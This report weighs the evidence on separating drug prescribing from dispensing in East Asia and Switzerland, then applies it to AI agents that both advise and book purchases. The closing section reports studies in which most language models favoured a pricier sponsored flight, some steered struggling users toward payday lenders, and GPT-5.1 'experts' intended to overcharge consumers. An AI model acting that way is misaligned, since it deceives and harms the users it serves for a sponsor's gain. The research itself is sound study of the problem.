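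Paying for tasks should at least show how often pharmacists do them, but not whether patients are healthier as a result. It will also give pharmacies a reason to make calls that nobody needs. On the present evidence, the critics are right that Japan has not shown it gets good value from the 2.4 trillion yen a year it spends on pharmacy services, though they have not shown that paying doctors to dispense again would be better.

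## Is separation needed if the profit can be removed another way?

A government can abolish the drug margin and still let doctors dispense. South Korea formally did this in the months before its ban, but buyers could evade the price rule by reporting false prices. China has tried it on a much larger scale. Its public hospitals, which provide more than 90 per cent of the country's medical care and sell about 80 per cent of its drugs, officially no longer make a profit on drugs.

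### How China's zero-markup policy worked

From 1954 the Chinese government let public hospitals add 15 per cent to the purchase price of a drug, according to *How Did Zero-Markup Medicines Policy Change Prescriptions in the Eyes of Patients?*. The mark-up compensated for small subsidies and low fees. Fang and colleagues write that a hospital could charge only 5 to 12 yuan (about $0.80 to $1.80) for a consultation around 2010, and that profit from drugs made up 51 per cent of community hospitals' revenue in 2009. The 51 per cent must refer to drug sales, not profit, because even a hospital that sold only drugs at a 15 per cent mark-up would make an official profit of just 13 per cent of its revenue.

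Under China's zero-markup policy of 2009, a hospital that buys a drug for 100 has to sell it for 100. Before, it could charge 115. The policy began in village clinics and township health centres and reached county hospitals from 2012. All public hospitals had joined by 2017, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *China's public hospitals rein in unreasonable pricing* (2018).

Each province also began to buy essential medicines through central bidding. This makes purchase prices harder to fake than they were in South Korea, where the insurer relied on what buyers reported. But several makers of the same drug usually win the bidding and the hospital chooses among them, so a maker still has a reason to reward the hospital or the doctor. Such rewards could exceed the official 15 per cent mark-up, which was all the policy removed. Hidden deals with suppliers may have raised hospitals' real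 income from some drugs to about 40 per cent of the price, according to *The impacts of public hospital comprehensive reform policies on hospital medicine cost*.

### Why doctors might have prescribed more

Ending the mark-up lowers the price of drugs by 13 per cent, so spending was bound to fall a little even if doctors prescribed as before. The amount of medicine prescribed is a better test of their motives, and it could have risen or fallen. Cheaper drugs save patients money, so a doctor who thought only of the patient might prescribe more.

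Fang and colleagues use a model to work out when the amount should fall. In it, the doctor keeps adding medicine until the health benefit of the next unit, measured in money, drops to

γ × price − α × margin

where γ is the share of the price that the patient pays and α is the weight the doctor gives to income relative to the patient's welfare. The higher this threshold, the less medicine the patient gets. Suppose the price is 115, the margin is 15 and the patient pays 40 per cent:

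| Threshold | Before the policy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who gives income little weight (α = 0.2) | 46 − 3 = 43 | 40 |
| Doctor who gives income more weight (α = 0.6) | 46 − 9 = 37 | 40 |

When the margin disappears, the doctor with an α of 0.2 prescribes more and the doctor with an α of 0.6 prescribes less. In this model, prescribing falls only if α is greater than γ, although any weight on income is enough if the patient pays a fixed sum whatever the drug costs. A fall in the amount of medicine prescribed is therefore fairly strong evidence that income influenced doctors.

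### Fewer drugs and more of other services

Fang and colleagues tested this in a county of 422,000 people in western China. Its 18 township health centres came under the policy in October 2010, while its county hospitals could keep the mark-up for three more years. The researchers used insurance claims for 82,356 hospital admissions, with 13 of the county hospitals as the comparison group. The unadjusted averages were:

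| Yuan per admission | Township centres, before | After | County hospitals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 582 | 419 | 1,058 | 1,169 |
| Everything else | 457 | 687 | 1,753 | 2,123 |
| Total | 1,039 | 1,106 | 2,811 | 3,292 |

After adjusting for patients' illnesses and other differences, they estimate that the policy lowered drug spending per admission by 47 per cent and raised all other spending by 32 per cent. Charges for beds, nursing and tests, over which doctors have the most discretion, rose by 25 to 42 per cent. Charges for medical materials hardly changed.

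For drugs that both kinds of hospital prescribed throughout the period, doctors prescribed about 16 per cent less per patient, even though the price also fell by about 16 per cent. The township centres also had to stop prescribing drugs that were not on a national list of essential medicines, but this can't explain much of the fall, because listed drugs already made up 89 per cent of their prescriptions.

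Fang and colleagues conclude that other services almost fully replaced the lost drug spending, but their figures suggest that only about half was replaced. Drugs made up 56 per cent of a township centre's average bill before the policy, so a 47 per cent fall in drug spending would cut the bill by about 26 per cent, while a 32 per cent rise in other spending would add back 14 per cent of the original bill. The net fall would be 12 per cent, close to the 11 per cent they estimate directly. The 11 per cent fall could be due to chance, but a similar estimate of 12.6 per cent, from an analysis that follows individual doctors over time, probably is not.

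Any saving also depends on how many people went to hospital. Admissions to the township centres fell by 38 per cent relative to the county hospitals. The average admission cost 1,080 yuan at a township centre and 3,133 yuan at a county hospital. If more than about a third of the patients missing from the township centres went to a county hospital instead, at its average cost, there was no saving on this group. Fang and colleagues found little change in the mix of illnesses at either kind of hospital, which is evidence against a shift of the sickest patients but does not rule out a shift of more typical ones.

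Yi, Miller and colleagues (2015) found the opposite for admissions in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy*. They collected representative data on China's township health centres before and after the reform. Drug revenue fell sharply, but inpatient care doubled, apparently because the centres were looking for income rather than because more people were ill. According to Fang and colleagues, the study compared centres that had relied heavily on drug sales with centres that had relied on them less. Its sample of 43 centres represents the country better than a single county does, so the doubling should be taken seriously. An unnecessary hospital stay is usually worse for the patient than an unnecessary drug.

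### Did total spending fall anywhere?

The largest study, *Intended and unintended impacts of price changes for drugs and medical services* (Fu, Li and Yip, 2018), covers hospitals in 1,880 counties from 2009 to 2014. Drug spending fell, spending on medical services rose, and total health spending did not measurably change. The government intended part of the rise in services, because it had raised service fees at the same time to compensate hospitals. It did not intend the increase in tests and medical consumables, which appeared at hospitals that had depended most on drug income. In 2017 the government extended the zero-markup rule to consumables (Liu et al., 2021).

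Smaller studies mostly agree:

- A study in Shandong province, which Fang and colleagues cite, followed 1,466 patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. They made more visits after the reform, and their total spending stayed the same.
- In Shanghai, *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand* covers 150 public hospitals. Drug spending fell, spending on services and tests rose, and the cost to patients did not change. The design is weaker than that of the studies above.

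One comparison had a better result for patients. *The Financial Impact of the ‘Zero-Markup Policy for Essential Drugs’ on Patients* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2015) compared Ningshan county hospital, which had adopted the policy, with the hospital in Zhenping county. The cost of a visit fell by 11 per cent, according to a summary published by CHPAMS, a society for research on Chinese health policy. But the Ningshan hospital also treated more patients and kept up its total income, so the saving per visit did not mean that the county spent less. Because the study compared only two hospitals, any other change at one of them would also look like an effect of the policy.

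Separation has much the same weakness. Korean doctors recovered their lost drug income through higher fees, and Taiwan's insurer paid compensation that probably exceeded the savings. Taiwanese clinics replaced much less of their lost income with tests than Chinese hospitals did, but this may have little to do with how each government removed the margin, because small clinics have hardly any of the beds, nursing and laboratories that hospitals can charge for.

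The evidence on patients' health is limited. Fang and colleagues found no change in the share of patients readmitted to hospital within two weeks or a month. But only 2.6 per cent were readmitted within a month, and many kinds of harm would never lead to readmission.

### Swiss doctors who started selling drugs

All of this evidence comes from East Asia, where patients have long expected medicine from their doctor and governments have kept fees low. Switzerland offers a test in a different setting. Most of its German-speaking cantons let doctors dispense, and the canton of Zurich changed its rule for only some doctors.

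From 1951 the Swiss canton of Zurich banned doctors from dispensing drugs in its two largest cities, Zurich and Winterthur, but allowed it everywhere else. In November 2008, 53.7 per cent of the canton's voters chose to end the ban. After several legal disputes, doctors in the two cities began dispensing in May 2012. *Rents for Pills* (Müller, Schmid and Gerfin, 2022) compared these doctors with those in the rest of the canton, where the rules had not changed.

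Drug costs rose by 20 to 30 francs per patient a year, or 4 to 5 per cent, as Schmid explains in the CSS Institute's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). The doctors chose smaller packs and more profitable brands, at least for the three active ingredients that the researchers examined closely. They did not give drugs to more patients or prescribe higher doses, and patients' health did not suffer.

The profit motive is therefore not unique to East Asia, but it affected prescribing differently in Zurich. Many of the Chinese doctors in Lu's experiment prescribed a drug the patient did not need, while the Swiss doctors sold patients much the same treatment in a more profitable form.

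Doctors whose patients belonged to managed-care plans, which charge lower premiums and limit which doctors a patient may see, showed no clear increase. These doctors may have held back because the plan could drop them, or the doctors who join such plans may be less interested in drug income. If the plans themselves caused the restraint, an insurer could restrain dispensing doctors without stopping them from dispensing or removing their profit on drugs.

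### Why another Swiss estimate is ten times larger

In *Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior*, Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich (2018) compared doctors in parts of German-speaking Switzerland that allowed dispensing with doctors in parts that banned it, between 2008 and 2012. They estimated that dispensing raised drug costs by 52 per cent for general practitioners and 56 per cent for specialists. For general practitioners, they estimated that it raised the amount of medicine per patient by 56 per cent and lowered the average price of a day's treatment by 4 per cent. For specialists, the estimates were 74 per cent and 20 per cent.

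This comparison is reliable only if the researchers adjusted for everything else that differs between the two groups of doctors. They adjusted for many characteristics of doctors, patients and locations, and they point out that most cantons set their rules decades ago. Still, doctors whose patients need a lot of medicine gain more from dispensing and are more likely to do it. The Zurich study largely avoids this problem because it follows doctors through a change in the rule.

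The Zurich estimate could understate the long-run effect, since it covers less than three years and doctors' habits may change slowly. If it averages in doctors who never took up dispensing, it also understates the effect on those who did. But it is hard to believe that correcting for these two problems would raise the effect from 5 per cent to 50.

Bodnar and colleagues' estimate for England is also modest, with dispensing raising drug costs per patient by 3.1 per cent. In *Do Financial Incentives Alter Physician Prescription Behavior?*, Ahammer and Zilic study more than 16 million Austrian prescriptions. Dispensing doctors in Upper Austria generated 33.2 per cent higher drug costs in the raw figures, but the overall effect turned slightly negative when Ahammer and Zilic looked only at patients whom chance had assigned to a doctor. Simple comparisons of dispensing and non-dispensing doctors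 can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of dispensing.

### Can a fixed fee replace the margin?

A doctor who earns nothing from dispensing still has to store the drugs and pay someone to hand them out. Schmid proposes a margin that does not depend on the drug's price. Doctors could then keep dispensing, as voters in some cantons want, with no financial reason to choose expensive products.

Switzerland moved in this direction on 1 July 2024. Pharmacies and dispensing doctors there receive the same regulated mark-up, which until then was much higher for brand-name drugs than for generics, according to FMH (2024), the Swiss doctors' association. The mark-up has one part that rises with the factory price and another that is fixed for each pack. The government reduced the first and mostly raised the second, as two examples from BAG's *Anpassung Vertriebsanteil* (2024), a fact sheet from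 the federal health office, illustrate:

| Swiss francs | Dafalgan (a painkiller), 16 tablets | Aspirin Cardio, 98 tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Factory price | 2.68 | 5.84 |
| Mark-up before July 2024 | 4.32 | 8.70 |
| Mark-up since July 2024 | 9.16 | 9.35 |

Selling the more expensive product used to bring in 4.38 francs more, and now brings in 19 centimes more. The seller does not keep the whole mark-up, because it also has to cover wholesalers. As a side effect, some cheap drugs became much more expensive, and the retail price of the painkiller rose from 7.20 to 12.15 francs.

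The new mark-up still rewards selling more packs. Two packs of the painkiller bring in 18.32 francs, twice as much as one. England pays practices partly through a fixed fee per pack, and Bodnar and colleagues found that dispensing practices there prescribe smaller packs. Taiwan's flat payment for each day of medicine rewarded clinics for giving a cheap drug to nearly everyone. A fee per patient per year would avoid both problems, but it would tempt doctors to leave out drugs that patients need. Changing how doctors are paid can therefore reduce the profit motive a good deal without separation, but any payment for dispensing will reward some prescribing choices over others.

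### What a second reader catches

Separation has another purpose, which is to have someone other than the prescriber read the prescription and catch errors such as a mistyped dose. Even a payment system that removed all profit from dispensing would not provide this check.

In Japan, a pharmacist who doubts a prescription must ask the doctor before dispensing it, and cannot change it without the doctor's consent. South Korea adds a national computer system that warns of dangerous combinations and duplicate drugs, both when the doctor writes the prescription and when the pharmacist fills it. The warning to the doctor does not depend on separation, since a dispensing doctor's computer could display it too.

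*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports how often pharmacists at two large Taiwanese hospitals suggested changes to a prescription. Between 2012 and 2018, the pharmacists filled an average of 463,587 prescriptions and made 1,410 suggestions a month, or 30 suggestions for every 10,000 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 89 per cent of them.

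| | Average per month | Per 10,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: doctor had made an error entering the order | 499 | 10.8 |
| Accepted: computer had raised an alert | 389 | 8.4 |
| Accepted: pharmacist noticed without an alert | 363 | 7.8 |
| Not accepted | 158 | 3.4 |

The 363 suggestions in the third row, such as lowering the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys, are the best measure of what a pharmacist adds to good software. Pharmacists made them for about one prescription in 1,300, or more than 4,000 prescriptions a year at these two hospitals. Some of the errors could have been serious, but Shao and colleagues did not measure how many patients the suggestions saved from harm.

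The pharmacists also made mistakes. The two hospitals recorded 8 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions, such as the wrong drug or the wrong amount. One hospital recorded 13 per 10,000 and the other only 1, but these records depend on what staff report, so the gap probably has more to do with reporting than with skill. Suggestions may be better recorded, because the hospitals paid pharmacists up to NT$100 (about $3.30) for each one they reported.

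All these pharmacists worked for the same hospitals as the doctors, so a pharmacist can check a doctor's prescriptions without working for a separate business. But the pharmacist must be able to disagree with the doctor without risking their job. At a hospital with hundreds of pharmacists, no single doctor can dismiss a pharmacist. In a small clinic, the doctor who wrote the prescription usually pays the pharmacist's salary.

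Checks on this scale would not show up in national statistics. Yokoi and Tashiro thought that doctors and pharmacists might improve prescribing by watching each other, and they took the lack of a clear fall in the number of drugs as a sign that this was not happening in Japan. But if pharmacists removed one drug from 30 of every 10,000 prescriptions, the average of 2.95 drugs per prescription would fall by only 0.003, a change too small for a comparison of 47 prefectures to detect.

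### Why the check is often weak

A pharmacy that depends on one clinic's prescriptions can lose a lot by annoying the doctor. Suppose a Japanese gate pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions a month, all from the clinic next door, and earns the basic fee of 470 yen on each. Suppose also that one query in 1,000 offends the doctor so badly that the pharmacy loses the clinic's patients for a year. The pharmacy would lose 5.64 million yen in fees, so the expected cost of each query is 5,640 yen, twelve times the fee on the prescription. For a pharmacy of the same size that gets 2 per cent of its prescriptions from that clinic, the expected cost is only 113 yen. The one-in-1,000 chance is invented, and Japanese doctors are not allowed to tell patients which pharmacy to use. But whatever the chance, the pharmacy next door has about fifty times as much at stake.

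This is worse when the doctor owns the pharmacy next door, as some in Taiwan reportedly do, because the pharmacist then has to question the owner's prescriptions.

Even an independent pharmacy has little reason to object to a drug that is unnecessary but harmless, because it earns the margin on that drug. Its pharmacist does have professional and legal reasons to stop a dangerous prescription.

The pharmacist also lacks the final say over which drug the patient gets, and for good reason, having not examined the patient and perhaps not knowing the diagnosis. So the pharmacist's check works mainly on honest mistakes, which a doctor is glad to correct. A doctor who added a drug for profit can just say that the patient needs it. The check is therefore no substitute for removing the profit margin, and it works better once the margin is gone.

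The high acceptance rate in Taiwan's hospitals makes the check look stronger than it is, because pharmacists choose which problems to raise. When they were busier, they raised fewer, and they seem to have dropped the contentious ones first. With each additional prescription per pharmacist per day, the number of suggestions doctors accepted fell by nearly 2 per cent and the number they rejected by 6 per cent. Busy pharmacists also responded less often to the computer's alerts, though they kept correcting simple entry errors.

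### What patients and insurers pay for separation

Careful checking takes time. At the two Taiwanese hospitals, the daily workload fell from 53 prescriptions per pharmacist to 47 over the study period, and the rate of suggestions rose by 12 per cent. Filling 10,000 prescriptions at the lighter workload takes about 24 more days of a pharmacist's work and, going by these figures, produces three or four more suggestions, or roughly a week of work for each. Better software probably accounts for some of the increase, and the extra time may have had other benefits, such as better advice to patients.

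Separation means paying pharmacists for their services. In Switzerland, a pharmacy charges the same price for a drug as a dispensing doctor would, plus a separate service fee. EFK, the federal audit office, lists this fee as part of the price of every prescription drug that insurance covers. Japan's pharmacies also charge for their services.

Dispensing doctors also save patients time by sparing them many trips to the pharmacy, which matters most to people who are ill, frail or far from a town. Consistent with this, support for dispensing in the Zurich vote was strongest in rural areas. The two cities that the change would affect voted against it, perhaps because their residents had pharmacies close by.

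If a ban on dispensing saves 20 to 30 francs per patient a year, as in the Zurich estimate, and the patient collects medicine five times a year, the saving is roughly 4 to 6 francs a trip. Many people would pay that to avoid a second stop after seeing the doctor, so a Swiss canton that wanted only to save money would have a weak case for a ban. The case is stronger where doctors prescribe drugs that patients don't need, because a ban may then spare patients side effects as well as expense.

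Lost coordination seems to be a smaller problem. Chen, Gertler and Yang found no clear sign of harm when Taiwanese clinics stopped dispensing, though their estimates were imprecise. Shared records can also replace some of the contact between doctor and pharmacist. The software at the two Taiwanese hospitals can check a prescription against drugs from other hospitals, which a doctor who dispenses alone would not know about.

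### Four arrangements compared

Removing the official margin does not require separation, and a large hospital can have a second person check prescriptions without it. The case for separation is strongest for small clinics, because they have no independent pharmacist and insurers can hardly track their hidden discounts. Even there, separation works as intended only if the pharmacy does not depend on the doctor and drug companies do not pay the doctor in some other way.

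The table lists China's hospitals as combining prescribing and dispensing because the reform left both inside the hospital. It lists Taiwan's clinics with an in-house pharmacist as separating them because the law there requires a second professional, even though the doctor employs the pharmacist.

| Roles | Prescriber's margin | Where | Effect on drugs and spending | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
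| Joined | Kept | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan before their reforms; Japanese doctors who still dispense; the cities of Zurich and Winterthur since 2012 | More drugs or more profitable ones; costs up 4–5% in the two Swiss cities | None required |
| Joined | Removed | China's public hospitals; South Korea from November 1999 to June 2000, on paper | In one Chinese county, drug spending per admission down 47% and other services up 32%; little or no overall saving in most Chinese studies | Only the hospital's own pharmacists |
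| Split | Kept | Taiwanese clinics that employ a pharmacist or own the pharmacy next door | No clear change at clinics that hired a pharmacist | Works for the prescriber |
| Split | Removed, apart from rebates | South Korea since July 2000; Taiwanese clinics that use independent pharmacies; about four fifths of prescriptions in Japan | Drug spending down about 7% at Taiwanese clinics that never hired a pharmacist; somewhat fewer antibiotics for colds in South Korea; no convincing estimate for Japan | Independent, unless the pharmacy relies on one clinic |

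## What does this suggest for AI agents that advise and AI agents that act?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user. Suppose a traveller asks one to find and book a flight to Mumbai, and two flights suit her equally well. One costs $600, and the other costs $1,350 and earns the company that runs the agent a 10 per cent commission, or $135, from the airline. If the agent recommends and books the $1,350 flight, she may never learn that the cheaper one existed, which puts her in much the same position as the patient of a doctor who both prescribes and sells medicine.

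To separate the roles of advising and acting, the company would need two AI agents. The adviser compares flights and recommends one, but it cannot book anything. After the traveller chooses, the executor books that flight and nothing else. Separating income as well would mean that the company running the adviser earns the same whatever the adviser recommends, and that training rewards the adviser equally for each answer, even if it tells her to stay at home.

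The comparison with medicine is this report's own inference. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), comes closest to making it. The brief cites a physician's duty to put the patient's welfare above personal gain but does not mention doctors who sell drugs.

### Splitting the work between AI systems

Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford proposes a division of work that he calls an open agency. Some models generate many possible plans, others help people compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and a schedule. His everyday example is travel planning, where the final task is making the reservations. For the trip to Mumbai, one model would suggest itineraries, a second would compare them, the traveller would pick one, and a third model would book it with permission to spend up to $600.

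Drexler's concern is safety. He wants to avoid a single powerful AI system that has its own goals and acts on plans it doesn't disclose. If one system must pass its plan to another system to carry out, people can read the plan first and reject it if it is poorly explained. The idea builds on his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which treats advanced AI as a set of services.

An open agency divides roles, and Drexler notes that large, capable models could fill all of them. He does not discuss how the models' owners earn money, so his description allows one company to run all three flight models and keep the $135.

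*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a later essay, says that any effective agent needs goals, the ability to plan, awareness of the situation and the means to act. It argues that separate components can supply these. In the flight example, the traveller supplies the goal, the adviser plans and the executor acts, but both AI agents need to know the situation. If she tells the adviser that she uses a wheelchair but the executor isn't told, the booking may go wrong. One reader replied that parts built separately will probably work less well together, though nobody can say how much less. Another reader, commenting on Drexler's post *The open agency model*, objected that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do.

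### Rewarding the adviser for its advice

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding what the model does so that it does more of it. An action normally gets credit for its later results as well:

credit for a recommendation = reward now + rewards later

*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement:

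credit for a recommendation = reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer estimates how much the step improves prospects, so the model can still learn to give advice that helps later. But the model isn't rewarded for what actually happens afterwards.

Suppose a company trains its adviser on commissions. Only the booking earns the $135 commission, so training strengthens whatever led to the booking, which could include flattering the sponsored airline or leaving out the price. If the company instead trained the adviser on an overseer's approval, the overseer might score the recommendation of the $600 flight at 9 and that of the $1,350 flight at 3, and the booking would not affect the reward.

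The method was designed for models that learn to reach a bad result through several steps, not for commissions. It accepts that a model may still learn to please the overseer in a single step, which is easier to deal with. It also needs an overseer who can recognize good advice. If the overseer cannot tell whether the cheaper flight suited the traveller, the credence-good problem has only moved from the traveller to the overseer. And if the overseer scores recommendations by the revenue they are likely to bring, the same method will train the model to recommend whatever the overseer expects to earn the most.

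### A duty of loyalty

Several legal scholars would let one AI agent both advise and act, and would regulate whom it serves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the law on people who act for others, which requires them to act loyally for the benefit of the person they represent. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), this duty means that all the benefits of their actions go to that person. On that reading, the $135 belongs to the traveller.

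Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that build and run AI agents, because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages. The companies would have to:

- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the AI agent
- avoid steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user
- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more
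- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

A company could still collect the $135 under these rules if it disclosed the commission and did not steer the traveller to a worse deal. Similarly, US investment advisers must put clients first but typically deal with conflicts of interest through disclosure and consent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (2025). Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough for AI agents, since the user may never see the options that the agent rejected. They also expect few lawsuits, because each traveller loses little and does not know it.

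Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* makes a similar case and asks how someone who buys an airline ticket through an AI agent can know that the agent isn't charging more and taking a cut. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would bar AI agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

None of these proposals separates both roles and income:

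| Proposal | Separates roles? | Separates income? |
|---|---|---|
| Open agency | Yes | Not discussed |
| Training on approval | No | Only in training; the company may still earn a commission |
| Duty of loyalty | No | Partly; most versions allow payments that the company discloses |

### How assistants earn money from recommendations

Advertising in chatbots grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads in ChatGPT reached $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after their launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Amazon's advertisers can buy them too, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (September 2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants over several messages, runs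 an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad.

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so ads brought in less than a dollar a year for each of them. One $135 commission would bring in as much as a year of ads shown to more than 135 average users. If people start to buy flights and appliances through AI agents, companies will have a strong reason to take a commission on the sales.

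Amazon already combines advice and purchase. Its "Buy for Me" feature, launched in April 2025, buys products from other shops' websites without the user leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon added it to Alexa for Shopping, which also recommends products. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon does not tell users how the AI agent weighs their interests against Amazon's own products, profit and advertisers. Of the services described here, this is the closest to a dispensing doctor, though nobody has shown that Amazon's AI agent gives worse advice because it combines the two roles.

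Designers of advertising systems do not always count the user's interest. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) aims to maximize "social welfare", which it defines as the combined gains of advertisers and the platform. It also tries to make ads relevant and unobtrusive, but if a traveller overpaid by $750, that loss would not lower the total.

### Do language models favour a sponsor?

The flight example comes from an experiment in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 23 language models the job of a travel-booking assistant. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model, encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. The user asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one at almost twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial,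 so a model's bias towards a particular airline cannot explain the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Across all models, the rate was 64 per cent for users who seemed well off and 49 per cent for users who seemed poor. Doctors in Beijing likewise chose cheaper drugs for patients without insurance when the hospital would make the sale.

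In another test, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. The models had instructions to promote the lenders only where necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but every other model tested did so at least 60 per cent of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them with openly available weights. The ten open models chose the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When three language models classified the same replies, the rate ranged from 47 to 71 per cent depending on the grader.

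In the same study, adding a short request to the user's question cut the rate to 1.0 per cent. The paper presents this as asking for a neutral comparison table, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction leaves the model little room to favour a sponsor, and it would not help a traveller who cares about more than price. Instructing GPT-4o through the system prompt to serve only the customer worked less well, lowering its rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

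Both studies measure how readily a model goes along with a company's suggestion. This differs from a doctor's profit motive, because the model does not receive the commission. Maier and colleagues tested the difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo by telling it the size of the commission and the user's wealth:

| Sponsored flight recommended | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $50,000 | User has $200,000 |
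|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| Commission of 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| Commission of 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission twentyfold made almost no difference to this model, whereas Japanese doctors prescribed more of a blood-pressure drug when its margin was wider. A rule that halved commissions would therefore do little to change the model's behavior directly. If it had an effect, it would be on the company that decides whether to put the suggestion in the instructions. Wu and colleagues also found that most models responded inconsistently to the size of the commission, though some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that they had little room to recommend it more.

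Users may not notice such a tilt from the quality of the answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its replies scored only about 2 per cent lower on some standard tests.

### AI experts in a market for credence goods

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested AI agents in a game that economists use to study doctors and mechanics. GPT-5.1 played both sides, with four experts and four consumers in each market. Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A full treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

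When the experts had no particular objective, they charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the full one. Nothing stopped them from giving the cheap treatment and charging for the full one, and they always intended to. A consumer who accepted would gain 2 if the problem was small and lose 8 if it was big, an average loss of 3, so the AI consumers stayed away and the market collapsed.

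Erlei and Meub then changed the rules and the experts' instructions. When experts had to solve the problem, every consumer took part, but experts without concern for others still overcharged. Telling experts to care only about fairness, or only about the two players' combined payoff, removed most of the cheating. When the same group played 16 rounds together, prices fell and consumers took part, but experts without such instructions still intended to cheat almost every time.

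Another rule made experts charge for the treatment they actually gave. Under this rule, an expert who sets equal margins earns the same from either treatment, so its income doesn't depend on which one it prescribes, even though it still provides the treatment itself. Experts told to maximize their own payoff set equal margins of 3, with average prices of 5 and 9. Honest treatment at those prices would have been worth 3 to a consumer, but every consumer turned them down and accepted prices of 4 and 7 from experts with no set objective, whose margin was wider on the cheap treatment. That deal was worth only 1, less than staying away. The AI consumers looked at the prices and ignored the incentive they gave the expert. So a traveller cannot count on her own AI agent to notice that another one has a conflict of interest.

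Intending to cheat was also common among the experts with equal margins, although they had nothing to gain from it at these average prices. This may be partly because the instructions called the roles "Player A" and "Player B" and told every model to find a strategy for the game, which is not how people usually ask for advice.

Publishing an adviser's objective might help. Erlei and Meub summarize an earlier experiment with human consumers, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). In it, well-meaning human experts could win customers from selfish ones by delegating their decisions to a language model whose objective consumers could see. When consumers could not see the objective, they trusted AI experts less than human ones.

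### If one company runs both AI agents

Taiwan let clinics keep dispensing if they employed a pharmacist, and clinics that hired one showed no clear change in prescribing. Similarly, if a rule required separate AI agents to advise and to act, a company could comply by running both itself and keeping the commission. Companies already divide work between agents for other reasons. FedEx, for example, has separate AI agents to manage, audit and carry out tasks.

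The loophole would be wider than in Taiwan, where many small clinics could not afford a pharmacist. A second AI agent costs very little, so practically every company could use the exemption.

A useful rule would therefore also have to cover ownership. Hidden ownership is hard to prove, but regulators could look for the pattern that exposed Taiwan's next-door pharmacies, where a clinic and a pharmacy did nearly all their business with each other. An adviser would deserve a closer look if nearly all its users booked through the same small executor.

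### Payments that get around the rule

After South Korea banned dispensing by doctors, drug companies kept paying them through rebates. Similarly, an airline that can no longer pay the adviser's owner a commission could buy advertising from it instead. If the price of the ads doesn't depend on bookings, the owner has less reason to bias any single answer, but it still has a reason to keep a large advertiser happy. If the price does depend on bookings, the payment works like a commission. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better tools for measuring what ads achieve and new partnerships for attribution (working out which sales an ad led to), which make it easier to pay by results.

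OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users talk to a business's own AI agent after clicking an ad. The label helps because the traveller knows she has left the neutral adviser, but she is now getting advice from a party with a full stake in the sale.

Payments can also bias the list of flights before the adviser sees it. AI agents often search through tools that other companies run, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures tool servers that deliver ads to them. An adviser could therefore pass on a list that someone else has biased, even if its own owner earns nothing from the sale.

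Such payments may be easier to detect than Korean rebates in one respect, because a suggestion in a system prompt is a written record that an auditor can read. But Wu and colleagues point out that companies could also favour sponsors through the rewards they use in training, and a trained preference is not written down anywhere in the model.

### Income from whatever stays undivided

Chinese hospitals that lost their profit on drugs charged more for beds and tests. An adviser's owner could likewise earn more from travel insurance, from the traveller's data, or from longer conversations that leave room for more ads. The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would cover the data but not the longer conversations.

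A flat fee would only partly solve the problem. If the adviser's owner gets $5 for every booking, the owner has no reason to prefer the $1,350 flight, but still has a reason to have the adviser recommend flying instead of a video call. Taiwan's flat payment for each day of medicine had a similar flaw. A monthly subscription avoids this, though it rewards the owner for keeping the user subscribed.

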